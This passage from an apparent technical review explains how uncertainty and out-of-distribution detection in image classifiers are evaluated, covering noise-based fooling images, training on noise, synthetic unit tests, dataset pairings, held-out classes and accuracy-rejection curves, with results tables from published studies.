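For a text classifier, the closest equivalent of uniform noise is a string of random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). A real text with its words shuffled is a poor substitute. A shuffled football report still contains "goal" and "striker", so a classifier of news topics would be right to label it "sport" with high confidence.

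### Searching for images that fool a network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for noise that classifiers would label with high confidence. They started with random images, mutated them repeatedly, and kept the version to which the classifier gave the highest probability for each class. For each of the ten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced static that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The method worked less well on AlexNet, a network with 1,000 classes. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 22%, although the images for 45 classes reached 99%.

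A second version of the search built images from regular, often repeating patterns instead of separate pixels. It raised AlexNet's median confidence to 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contained details typical of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", so they were not pure noise.

An ensemble gave little protection. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of three networks with different designs, the search still found images for 231 classes with an average confidence of at least 90%. Three probabilities can average 0.9 only if each is at least 0.7, so all three networks favoured the same wrong class and disagreed too little to give much warning.

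Nguyen and colleagues also added such images to the training data as an extra class. This did not help the digit classifier. After 15 rounds of retraining, new searches still found images that it classified with 99.99% confidence. For the network with 1,000 classes, median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures in the new class. These pictures came from the same kind of pattern generator, and the network had learned to detect the generator's style rather than whether an image showed an object.

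A search can prove that confident errors exist, but measuring how common they are requires random noise. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) credits its recipes for uniform and Gaussian noise to a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which is also usually cited for using confidence as a baseline score to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Training a classifier on noise

Hein and colleagues tested both random noise and noise they adjusted to raise the network's confidence. They made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from uniform noise, then smoothed them all and stretched the contrast. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 0.949 on test photographs and 0.825 on this noise.

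For the adjusted version, they changed each pixel value by up to 0.3, in small steps that increased the network's confidence. The images still looked like noise, but mean confidence rose to 1.000.

They then trained new networks on equal numbers of photographs and noise images. The training objective was

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_k \log p(k \mid z)\right]$$

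where $z$ is a noise image. The first term is the usual penalty for misclassifying photographs. The second is the logarithm of the network's confidence on noise, which is lowest when all classes have equal probability. In a stronger version, called worst-case training below, each noise image is first adjusted to raise the network's confidence, and the penalty applies to the adjusted image. The table gives mean confidence for the three CIFAR-10 networks:

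| Images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Worst-case training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adjusted noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on noise solved the problem for plain noise without reducing accuracy. But the test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, so this was an in-distribution test, like testing a mixup-trained network on pixel averages.

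The results on adjusted noise show how narrow the improvement was. Each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can move up or down, which gives about $10^{925}$ combinations of directions around a single noise image. Training covered only about five million noise images, so it left many confident predictions close to them. Worst-case training removed most of these by searching for them. However, the test used the same limit of 0.3 per pixel value as that training, so it did not check larger changes.

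Confidence hardly changed on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of 100 other kinds of object. A classifier can therefore go from failing a noise test to passing it perfectly without becoming much more cautious about unfamiliar photographs that resemble its training data. The benefit did carry over to the house numbers, which look less like CIFAR-10. Similarly, worst-case training lowered the digit classifiers' confidence from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters.

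The result of the noise test also depends on the choice of score. The ordinary digit classifier did almost perfectly on the test by AUROC, although its probabilities for noise were far from equal. Its mean confidence on noise was 0.463, more than four times the 0.1 that equal probabilities would give. But its confidence on real digits was 0.991, so the AUROC for separating the two was 0.998.

Outlier exposure applies the same idea with large collections of real images instead of noise. Hein and colleagues preferred noise because it does not require choosing a particular image collection. Real images are more likely to cover the kind of input on which noise training had no effect, such as the CIFAR-100 photographs. Training on real images also leaves noise available as an independent test, as long as researchers do not use noise to train or tune the method.

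### Scaling noise until the network is certain

The theorem about ReLU networks predicts that almost any input leads to near-certainty if its values grow large enough. Hein and colleagues checked this by multiplying 10,000 uniform noise images by increasing factors until confidence reached 99.9%. Most of the resulting images were invalid because they had values above 1, so the researchers also clipped the values to the valid range and counted how many images still had a confidence above 95%.

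| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, worst-case training | Above 95% after clipping, ordinary | Above 95% after clipping, worst-case training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.5 | $3 \times 10^{15}$ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

After worst-case training, inputs had to be scaled by a larger factor before the classifier became certain for three of the datasets, but it still became certain for all of them, as the theorem implies. For CIFAR-100 the factor did not change, yet confident predictions on the clipped images disappeared, so a classifier's behaviour far outside the valid range is a poor guide to its behaviour within it.

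Clipping also changes the noise. With a factor of 8.1, every value above 0.12 becomes 1, so about 88% of the values are at the maximum and the image is mostly white with dark and coloured specks. With a factor of 45.3, the share is 98%. The ordinary and the worst-case networks were therefore tested on different images, which makes the last two columns hard to compare exactly.

The SVHN network shows that a classifier can pass both noise tests almost perfectly and still be overconfident on other images. After worst-case training, its mean confidence was 0.100 on noise and 0.101 on adjusted noise, but it was more than 95% confident on half of the clipped images, which were valid inputs and nearly white.

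### Adding noise to a real image

A different test adds noise to real images in steps. At low noise levels the object is still visible, so a confident prediction may be right. Because the images have labels, researchers can compare confidence with accuracy at each noise level, which is impossible with pure noise.

Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits. One of the classifiers was a random-set network, which gives evidence for groups of classes (such as "3 or 5") as well as for single ones. The table gives the accuracy of three methods:

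| Standard deviation of the noise | Standard network | Bayesian network | Random-set network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 93% | 98% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 79% | 80% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 43% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 25% | 38% |

If the standard network were calibrated at every noise level, its average confidence would fall from 0.93 to 0.29. Manchingal illustrates overconfidence with individual digits, such as a noisy 3 that the standard network labelled as an 8 with 96.9% confidence. The random-set network labelled it correctly with 42.7% confidence. Hand-picked examples show only that such errors occur. Plotting average confidence alongside accuracy would show how large the problem is.

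Adding enough noise to an image of a digit removes all information about its label. If all ten digits are equally common, the calibrated prediction is then 0.1 for each. Equal probabilities have a clearer meaning here than for pure noise, which never had a label.

As with in-between digits, epistemic uncertainty should rise only if the training data contained few similar images.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured epistemic uncertainty along such a series. Their network classified photographs of tomato leaves as healthy or as having one of two diseases. They added Gaussian noise to 100 test photographs at seven levels, from 0 to 0.2. At each level they ran Monte Carlo dropout 50 times per photograph and used the variance of the class probabilities to measure epistemic uncertainty. The average uncertainty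 rose with each increase in noise.

Mikriukov and colleagues studied when explanations of a prediction become unreliable by comparing uncertainty with the stability of maps showing which pixels influenced the network. Average stability fell at every step, giving a rank correlation of exactly −1 across the seven levels. This correlation reflects only the direction of change, and the experiment did not compare uncertainty with accuracy, so the results do not show whether uncertainty rose by the right amount.

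### Synthetic images as unit tests

Programmers use unit tests to check that small parts of a program handle simple cases correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues apply the idea to image classifiers in their benchmark NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It contains photographs of unfamiliar objects and 17 sets of 400 simple synthetic images. The synthetic images include noise made with the recipes described above, as well as plain black, white and grey images, images of a single random colour, and coloured stripes.

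Bitterwolf and colleagues set a threshold for each method that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs as familiar. The method fails a unit test if it also accepts more than 10% of the synthetic images, and a strong detector should fail none of the tests. They recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because an average over many kinds of image could hide a serious failure on one of them.

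The results below are for three networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. One score is confidence. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the training features. The figures are the percentages of synthetic images accepted as familiar:

| Network and score | Gaussian noise | Coin-flip noise | Shuffled pixels | Smoothed shuffled pixels | Black |
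| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT, confidence | 48 | 52 | 81 | 93 | 0 |
| BiT, distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EfficientNetV2, confidence | 0 | 0 | 14 | 52 | 0 |
| EfficientNetV2, distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, confidence | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, distance | 1 | 42 | 0 | 2 | 100 |

The results for EfficientNetV2 depended heavily on how the test images were made. A test with only Gaussian noise would have revealed no problem with its confidence score, which accepted half of the smoothed images. Neither confidence nor distance was reliable for every network. Distance corrected all the failures of BiT and EfficientNetV2 in the table, but with ConvNeXt it accepted every black image, while confidence accepted none.

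A black image is very different from almost any ordinary photograph, so ConvNeXt's hidden layers must have given it features close to those of the training images. SNGP and DDU are designed to prevent this kind of collapse by preserving distances between inputs. The collapse was common in the networks Bitterwolf and colleagues tested. The Mahalanobis distance and two related methods each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 models. A score that compares only the direction of the features with the class averages failed several tests on just seven.

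The number of images in a unit test can overstate its precision. The 400 black images differ only in size, so a method accepts either all of them or none. Such a test checks one input, and a nearby input may give a different result. With ConvNeXt, for example, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image but only 3% of the images filled with a single random colour.

Failing such a test matters in practice because a broken or covered camera can produce a black, white or grey image. But a network can pass without being close to fully uncertain. The confidence threshold was 0.38 for two of the networks in the study, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, so either could pass with a confidence of 0.3 on every black image. That is 300 times the confidence it would have if it gave all 1,000 classes equal probability.

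The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier, so its figures may not hold for newer classifiers. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses NINCO's photographs.

Methods that did well on the unit tests did not always do well on those photographs. CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text, did well on the unit tests with one of its two scores but was worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on the photographs. A vision transformer combined with the Mahalanobis distance did best overall on the photographs and passed all 17 unit tests, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seal photographs as familiar, often confusing the seals with sea lions.

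## Tests with unfamiliar real data

The fur seal photographs are part of the most common kind of uncertainty test, in which researchers train a classifier on one set of classes and then show it real images of something else. These images are more like what a classifier might receive in use than noise is. But two collections of images usually differ in more than their classes, which makes the results harder to interpret.

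### One dataset against another

Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, ran two standard pairings in both directions: handwritten digits against clothing, and CIFAR-10 photographs against the house numbers of SVHN. The table gives the AUROC for the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble of ten networks, with white noise for comparison:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | AUROC, white noise |
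| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Clothing | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.72 | 1.00 |

For the second pair, the results depend heavily on which dataset the classifier is trained on. Good results on noise also don't guarantee good results on unfamiliar real images, or the reverse. The CIFAR-10 ensemble separated noise from familiar images almost perfectly but did much worse on house numbers, while the digit ensemble separated clothing better than noise.

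Postels and colleagues also tried feature density, calculated from one layer of a single network at a time. With the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.04, far worse than random scores would give. In 96% of pairs, the house number scored as more typical than the CIFAR-10 photograph. When the network was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC reached 0.99, so testing only in that direction would have made the method look excellent.

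As with noise, a high AUROC does not mean that the class probabilities are sensible. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.99 on every familiar input and 0.98 on every unfamiliar one. If the uncertainty score is one minus confidence, the scores are 0.01 and 0.02. Every unfamiliar input scores higher than every familiar one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, even though the classifier may be 98% sure that an aeroplane is a cat. It would get the same AUROC if it gave every class equal probability on unfamiliar inputs.

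A threshold of 0.015 would make the first classifier's scores useful, but whoever chooses the threshold usually has only familiar inputs to work with. Many papers therefore also report the share of unfamiliar inputs that are wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the level Bitterwolf and colleagues used.

### Near and far pairs

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods and splits the unfamiliar datasets into "near" and "far" groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains small photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a split by content, so the paper groups ImageNet's unfamiliar datasets by how well existing methods performed on them. For ImageNet, the finding that near sets are harder is therefore partly true by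 definition.

The table gives the AUROC for three scores. Nearest neighbours measures the distance from an image's features to those of similar training images, and ASH removes the smaller feature values before computing a score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
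| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH was the best of the three on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best in every case. The far group was not always easier to detect than the near group. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 on the near group and 0.78 on the far group.

Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 photographs from one near set and 1,305 from a far one because their contents overlapped with the CIFAR classes. If a "far" set of street scenes includes a truck, a classifier that confidently answers "truck" is right, but the benchmark would count this as a failure. The researchers also left out two popular test sets because obvious processing artefacts made their images trivially easy to detect.

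### Holding out classes

Researchers can avoid most differences in cameras and processing by splitting one dataset, training the classifier on some classes and holding out others as unfamiliar inputs. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) did this with ImageNet in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*. They grouped the 1,000 classes into a tree by visual similarity, as measured by a pretrained network, then used 266 classes from one side of the first branch for training and 266 from the other side as unfamiliar inputs. The two groups are not especially similar, so a harder split is possible.

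Belghazi and Lopez-Paz rewrote eight algorithms from scratch and trained each one 60 times, with the same data splits and the same search for good settings. Predictive entropy was the best of their uncertainty scores. The table shows results for the larger network, without temperature scaling or spectral normalisation, at a threshold that flagged about 6% of familiar images:

| Method | AUROC | Unfamiliar images flagged |
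| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.869 | 38% |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 0.874 | 38% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.859 | 36% |
| Mixup | 0.860 | 36% |
| Softened labels | 0.843 | 32% |
| MIMO | 0.871 | 40% |

MIMO trains one network to classify several images at once, so it behaves like a small ensemble. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz recommend either MIMO or an ensemble, but the differences are small. Two of their other algorithms train exactly the same classifier as ordinary training and only add a separate uncertainty score. Their entropy results should therefore match those of ordinary training, yet they flagged about 36% of unfamiliar images, while ordinary training flagged about 38%. MIMO's lead over ordinary training is about as large as this accidental difference.

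Several methods with good theoretical or small-scale results did not do well at this larger scale. Spectral normalisation, which SNGP and DDU rely on, slightly reduced detection of unfamiliar inputs. Feature density, which had been almost perfect at separating clothing from Dirty-MNIST, was not competitive when there were 266 classes. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz also could not get good results from a type of radial basis function network, which they found hard to train at this scale.

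A more recent benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), uses labelling mistakes in ImageNet itself. It started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators checked each image using a language model's description, reverse image searches and comparisons with similar classes. They found that 962 did show a known class and 980 were too uncertain to label. The remaining 655 became the test set. One image, labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet, shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

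Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, their most accurate ImageNet classifier, with 21 detection scores. The table gives the lowest share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted by any score:

| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted | Best AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 33.1% | 0.927 |
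| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are optimistic because each row uses whichever score did best on that row's test images. Even so, the same classifier looks almost perfect on plants and poor on mislabelled images.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is also an extreme case because it contains only images that people had already mistaken for a known class. The training images came from a similar process, so some of them probably have the same kind of wrong label. If the training data include a few barbs labelled "electric ray", a classifier that confidently repeats the mistake has learned it from those examples rather than failed to notice something new.

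### Learning to recognise the test set

Some detection methods use examples of unfamiliar data to set their constants or train a separate detector. Testing them on new images from the same unfamiliar dataset does not show whether they detect unfamiliarity in general. For example, a detector trained on photos of house numbers could learn to recognize blurry close-ups and then miss other kinds of unfamiliar images.

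Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect on 11 pretrained ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. In the usual test, the detector trains on half of an unfamiliar dataset and faces the other half. In the stricter test, it trains on several unfamiliar datasets and faces one that it has never seen. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Detector | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, stricter | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, stricter |
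| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training on unfamiliar data | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear, 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear, all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that looked best in the usual test did worse in the stricter one than a score with no such training. The usual test inflated the results of detectors with more freedom to fit a particular dataset, especially those that could react to individual classes. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause this inflation.

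The same concern applies to outlier exposure. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it had the highest AUROC of any method on the near test sets for CIFAR-100, at 0.88, but the outliers used in training resembled one of those sets. On the far test sets, which the outliers did not resemble, its AUROC was 0.81, and several methods that used no outliers did better.

### When pretraining has covered almost everything

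It is now harder to know which images are new to a classifier, because many current classifiers start from a network already trained on a huge collection of internet images. A network trained only on CIFAR-100 has no pictures of aeroplanes in its training data, so the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 are new to it. A pretrained network may have been trained on many pictures of aeroplanes, even if the classifier built from it has no aeroplane class.

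Features from pretrained networks can help detect unfamiliar images. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) left the networks unchanged and learned which features were typical of the familiar dataset from its unlabelled images. With DINOv3, a large image network, their detector separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.943. As the networks improved, a simple distance score caught up with a more elaborate one, so the quality of the features mattered more than the choice of detector.

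Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from giving them sensible class probabilities. The detector can flag an aeroplane because the network represents aeroplanes well and the familiar dataset contains none. But it works separately from the classifier and does not change the classifier's probabilities for the aeroplane.

Vision-language models match images to text and have no fixed list of classes, so Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, define "unfamiliar" separately for each model. They paired images with 560 phrases for unusual things and counted a phrase as recognised if its similarity to the image exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that, for about 95% of 2,000 ordinary images, no phrase's similarity exceeded it.

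The 37 models Luo and colleagues tested recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the full set, so the same picture can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another. Newer models were not always better, with averages of 74.6% for models released in 2024 and 72.5% for those released in 2025. Every model scored lower on a harder subset. But that subset may contain more images that do not match their assigned phrases, because they chose it for its low similarity to those phrases and took some of its images from web searches.

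Rozumnyi and colleagues found that such models often fail because their list of names lacks a suitable alternative, not because they can't distinguish the images. SigLIP 2 wrongly accepted 72% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images when it had only the ImageNet class names to compare them with. Adding names of similar things, which a language model had suggested for each class, reduced this to 51%. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects on the list, it fell to 6%. In real use, no one could supply those names in advance, but the result shows that the model's features contain most of the information needed to reject these images.

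### Corruption by degrees

Besides adding noise in steps, researchers can gradually blur familiar images or change their contrast. Ovadia and colleagues made this design well known in 2019 by comparing several uncertainty methods under increasing corruption. ImageNet-C, a standard collection of corrupted images, has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As with noisy digits, the images keep their labels, so researchers can compare confidence with accuracy at each level.

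Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the familiar inputs in their ImageNet test, arguing that a detector should not flag a blurred dog as unknown. With confidence as the score, the near AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.61 and the far AUROC from 0.85 to 0.72. For most other methods, AUROC fell by a similar amount or more.

Part of that drop comes from the classifier being rightly less confident, because its accuracy on the familiar images also fell, from 76% to 54%. A score that flagged every one of these extra mistakes would look worse as a detector of unknown classes.

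Postels and colleagues found a related problem when they rotated digits in steps of 20° and added increasing noise to images of house numbers. They trained some networks to also reconstruct the input image from the hidden features, which encourages a network to keep details it does not need for classification. This extra task made the altered images easier to detect but left accuracy at each step almost unchanged. Uncertainty scores thus reacted very differently in networks that were about equally likely to be wrong, and one cannot tell from the detection results which reaction was right.

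### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Postels and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a necessary test of epistemic uncertainty but not a sufficient one. Whether an image will be misclassified depends on the classifier, not just on whether the image comes from another source. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should be high only for unfamiliar inputs that make the classifier perform worse.

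For example, suppose a cat-and-dog classifier receives 1,000 images:

| Images | Number | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear photographs of cats and dogs | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Blurred photographs of cats and dogs | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Photographs of foxes | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A perfect detector of unknown classes would flag the 100 foxes but miss the classifier's other 70 mistakes. A perfect detector of unusual images would flag the foxes and all the blurred photographs, including 70 that the classifier got right. A perfect detector of mistakes would flag 170 images, including 40 that look ordinary.

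To illustrate their doubts about detecting unknown classes, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The network was 95% accurate on the three known classes, but its training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.

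Uncertainty scores can also be high for familiar images, because some of them are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of unknown classes, the AUROC for distinguishing the two groups was around 0.6.

One of the failures Li and colleagues report does not show that the model's confidence is misplaced. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs. This shows that BART cannot tell the datasets apart, but SNLI requires the same three judgements, so many of the confident predictions may be right.

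Li and colleagues also test the usual remedies. An extra "unseen" class worked only for objects similar to its training examples. A network trained to label cups and skyscrapers "unseen" also rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. A Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting unknown classes as the familiar training data grew, because less uncertainty remained about its weights.

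Modelling the inputs directly does not solve the problem in general, as Li and colleagues show with two bell curves of standard deviation 1. Familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. Under a perfect model of the familiar values, −2 and +2 are equally unusual, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. The model's scores give an AUROC of 0.86, whereas ranking the values from low to high gives 0.92. That ranking would fail if the unfamiliar values centred on −2, so the best score depends on information about the unfamiliar data that researchers may not have.

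### The case for detection tests

For unknown classes, predicting mistakes and detecting unfamiliar inputs are the same task. A cat-and-dog classifier is wrong about every fox, so any score that predicts mistakes should flag foxes, and a detection test can show whether it does. The tasks differ mainly for altered images of known classes and for ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Testing on unknown classes is therefore useful as one part of an evaluation, which is how Postels and colleagues use it.

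Barkley and colleagues' results weaken the claim that a classifier has no reason to learn the necessary features, at least when it starts from a broadly pretrained network. Li and colleagues agree that such pretraining helps, but found that it did not remove the problem. Even with the largest network they tested, a linear detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images had an error of over 5% on a hard ImageNet pairing. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear detector might do better. In Lee and Kang's usual ImageNet test, though, a small neural network scored only slightly higher than the linear detector, 0.991 compared with 0.989.

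The objection to epistemic uncertainty also does not apply in every case. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited familiar data a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty cannot indicate whether an input is unfamiliar. But familiar data do not always determine every parameter, as Young's example with inputs A and B shows. The experiment with the Bayesian last layer could not have shown this, because the model's features were fixed and only the final weights were uncertain.

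### Scoring by mistakes

Researchers can use an accuracy–rejection curve to test directly whether uncertain predictions are more often wrong. They discard the most uncertain predictions first and recalculate the accuracy of the rest after each removal. Suppose one of four predictions is wrong. If it is discarded first, the accuracy starts at 0.75 and is 1 after each removal, averaging 0.94. If it is discarded last, the accuracies are 0.75, 0.67, 0.5 and 0, averaging 0.48. Unlike AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs, this average is higher when confident predictions on unusual inputs are correct.

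Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, used these curves to compare uncertainty with robustness, meaning how much the model could change before its predicted class did. They tested 14 small datasets of medical, financial and other records, with and without a shift between training and test data. Robustness was able to outperform uncertainty in both settings, and combining the two could do better still.

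One of the study's robustness measures depends on the gap between the top two class probabilities multiplied by how common the input is. If the class probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the product is 0.0098 for a type of input that makes up 1% of the data, but about 0.000001 for one that makes up a millionth. A rare input therefore gets a low score even if the classifier is almost certain about it. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, the models in this study can calculate how common an input is.

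### From benchmarks to classifiers in use

All these experiments use benchmark data. None followed a classifier in daily use in a clinic or a vehicle and compared its recorded uncertainty with its later mistakes. Benchmark figures can be misleading about daily use, partly because AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1% of a classifier's inputs are unfamiliar, and it flags 38% of those and 6% of familiar ones, as the ordinary ImageNet network did. Out of 10,000 images, it would flag 38 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 594 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 6% of its warnings would concern unfamiliar images.

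Records from a classifier in use would also need to include checks on a random sample of its confident predictions. If doctors check only the scans that a classifier marks as uncertain, its confident mistakes never enter the records, and its uncertainty will seem more reliable than it is. If 1% of confident predictions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, but measuring the error rate with any precision would take thousands.
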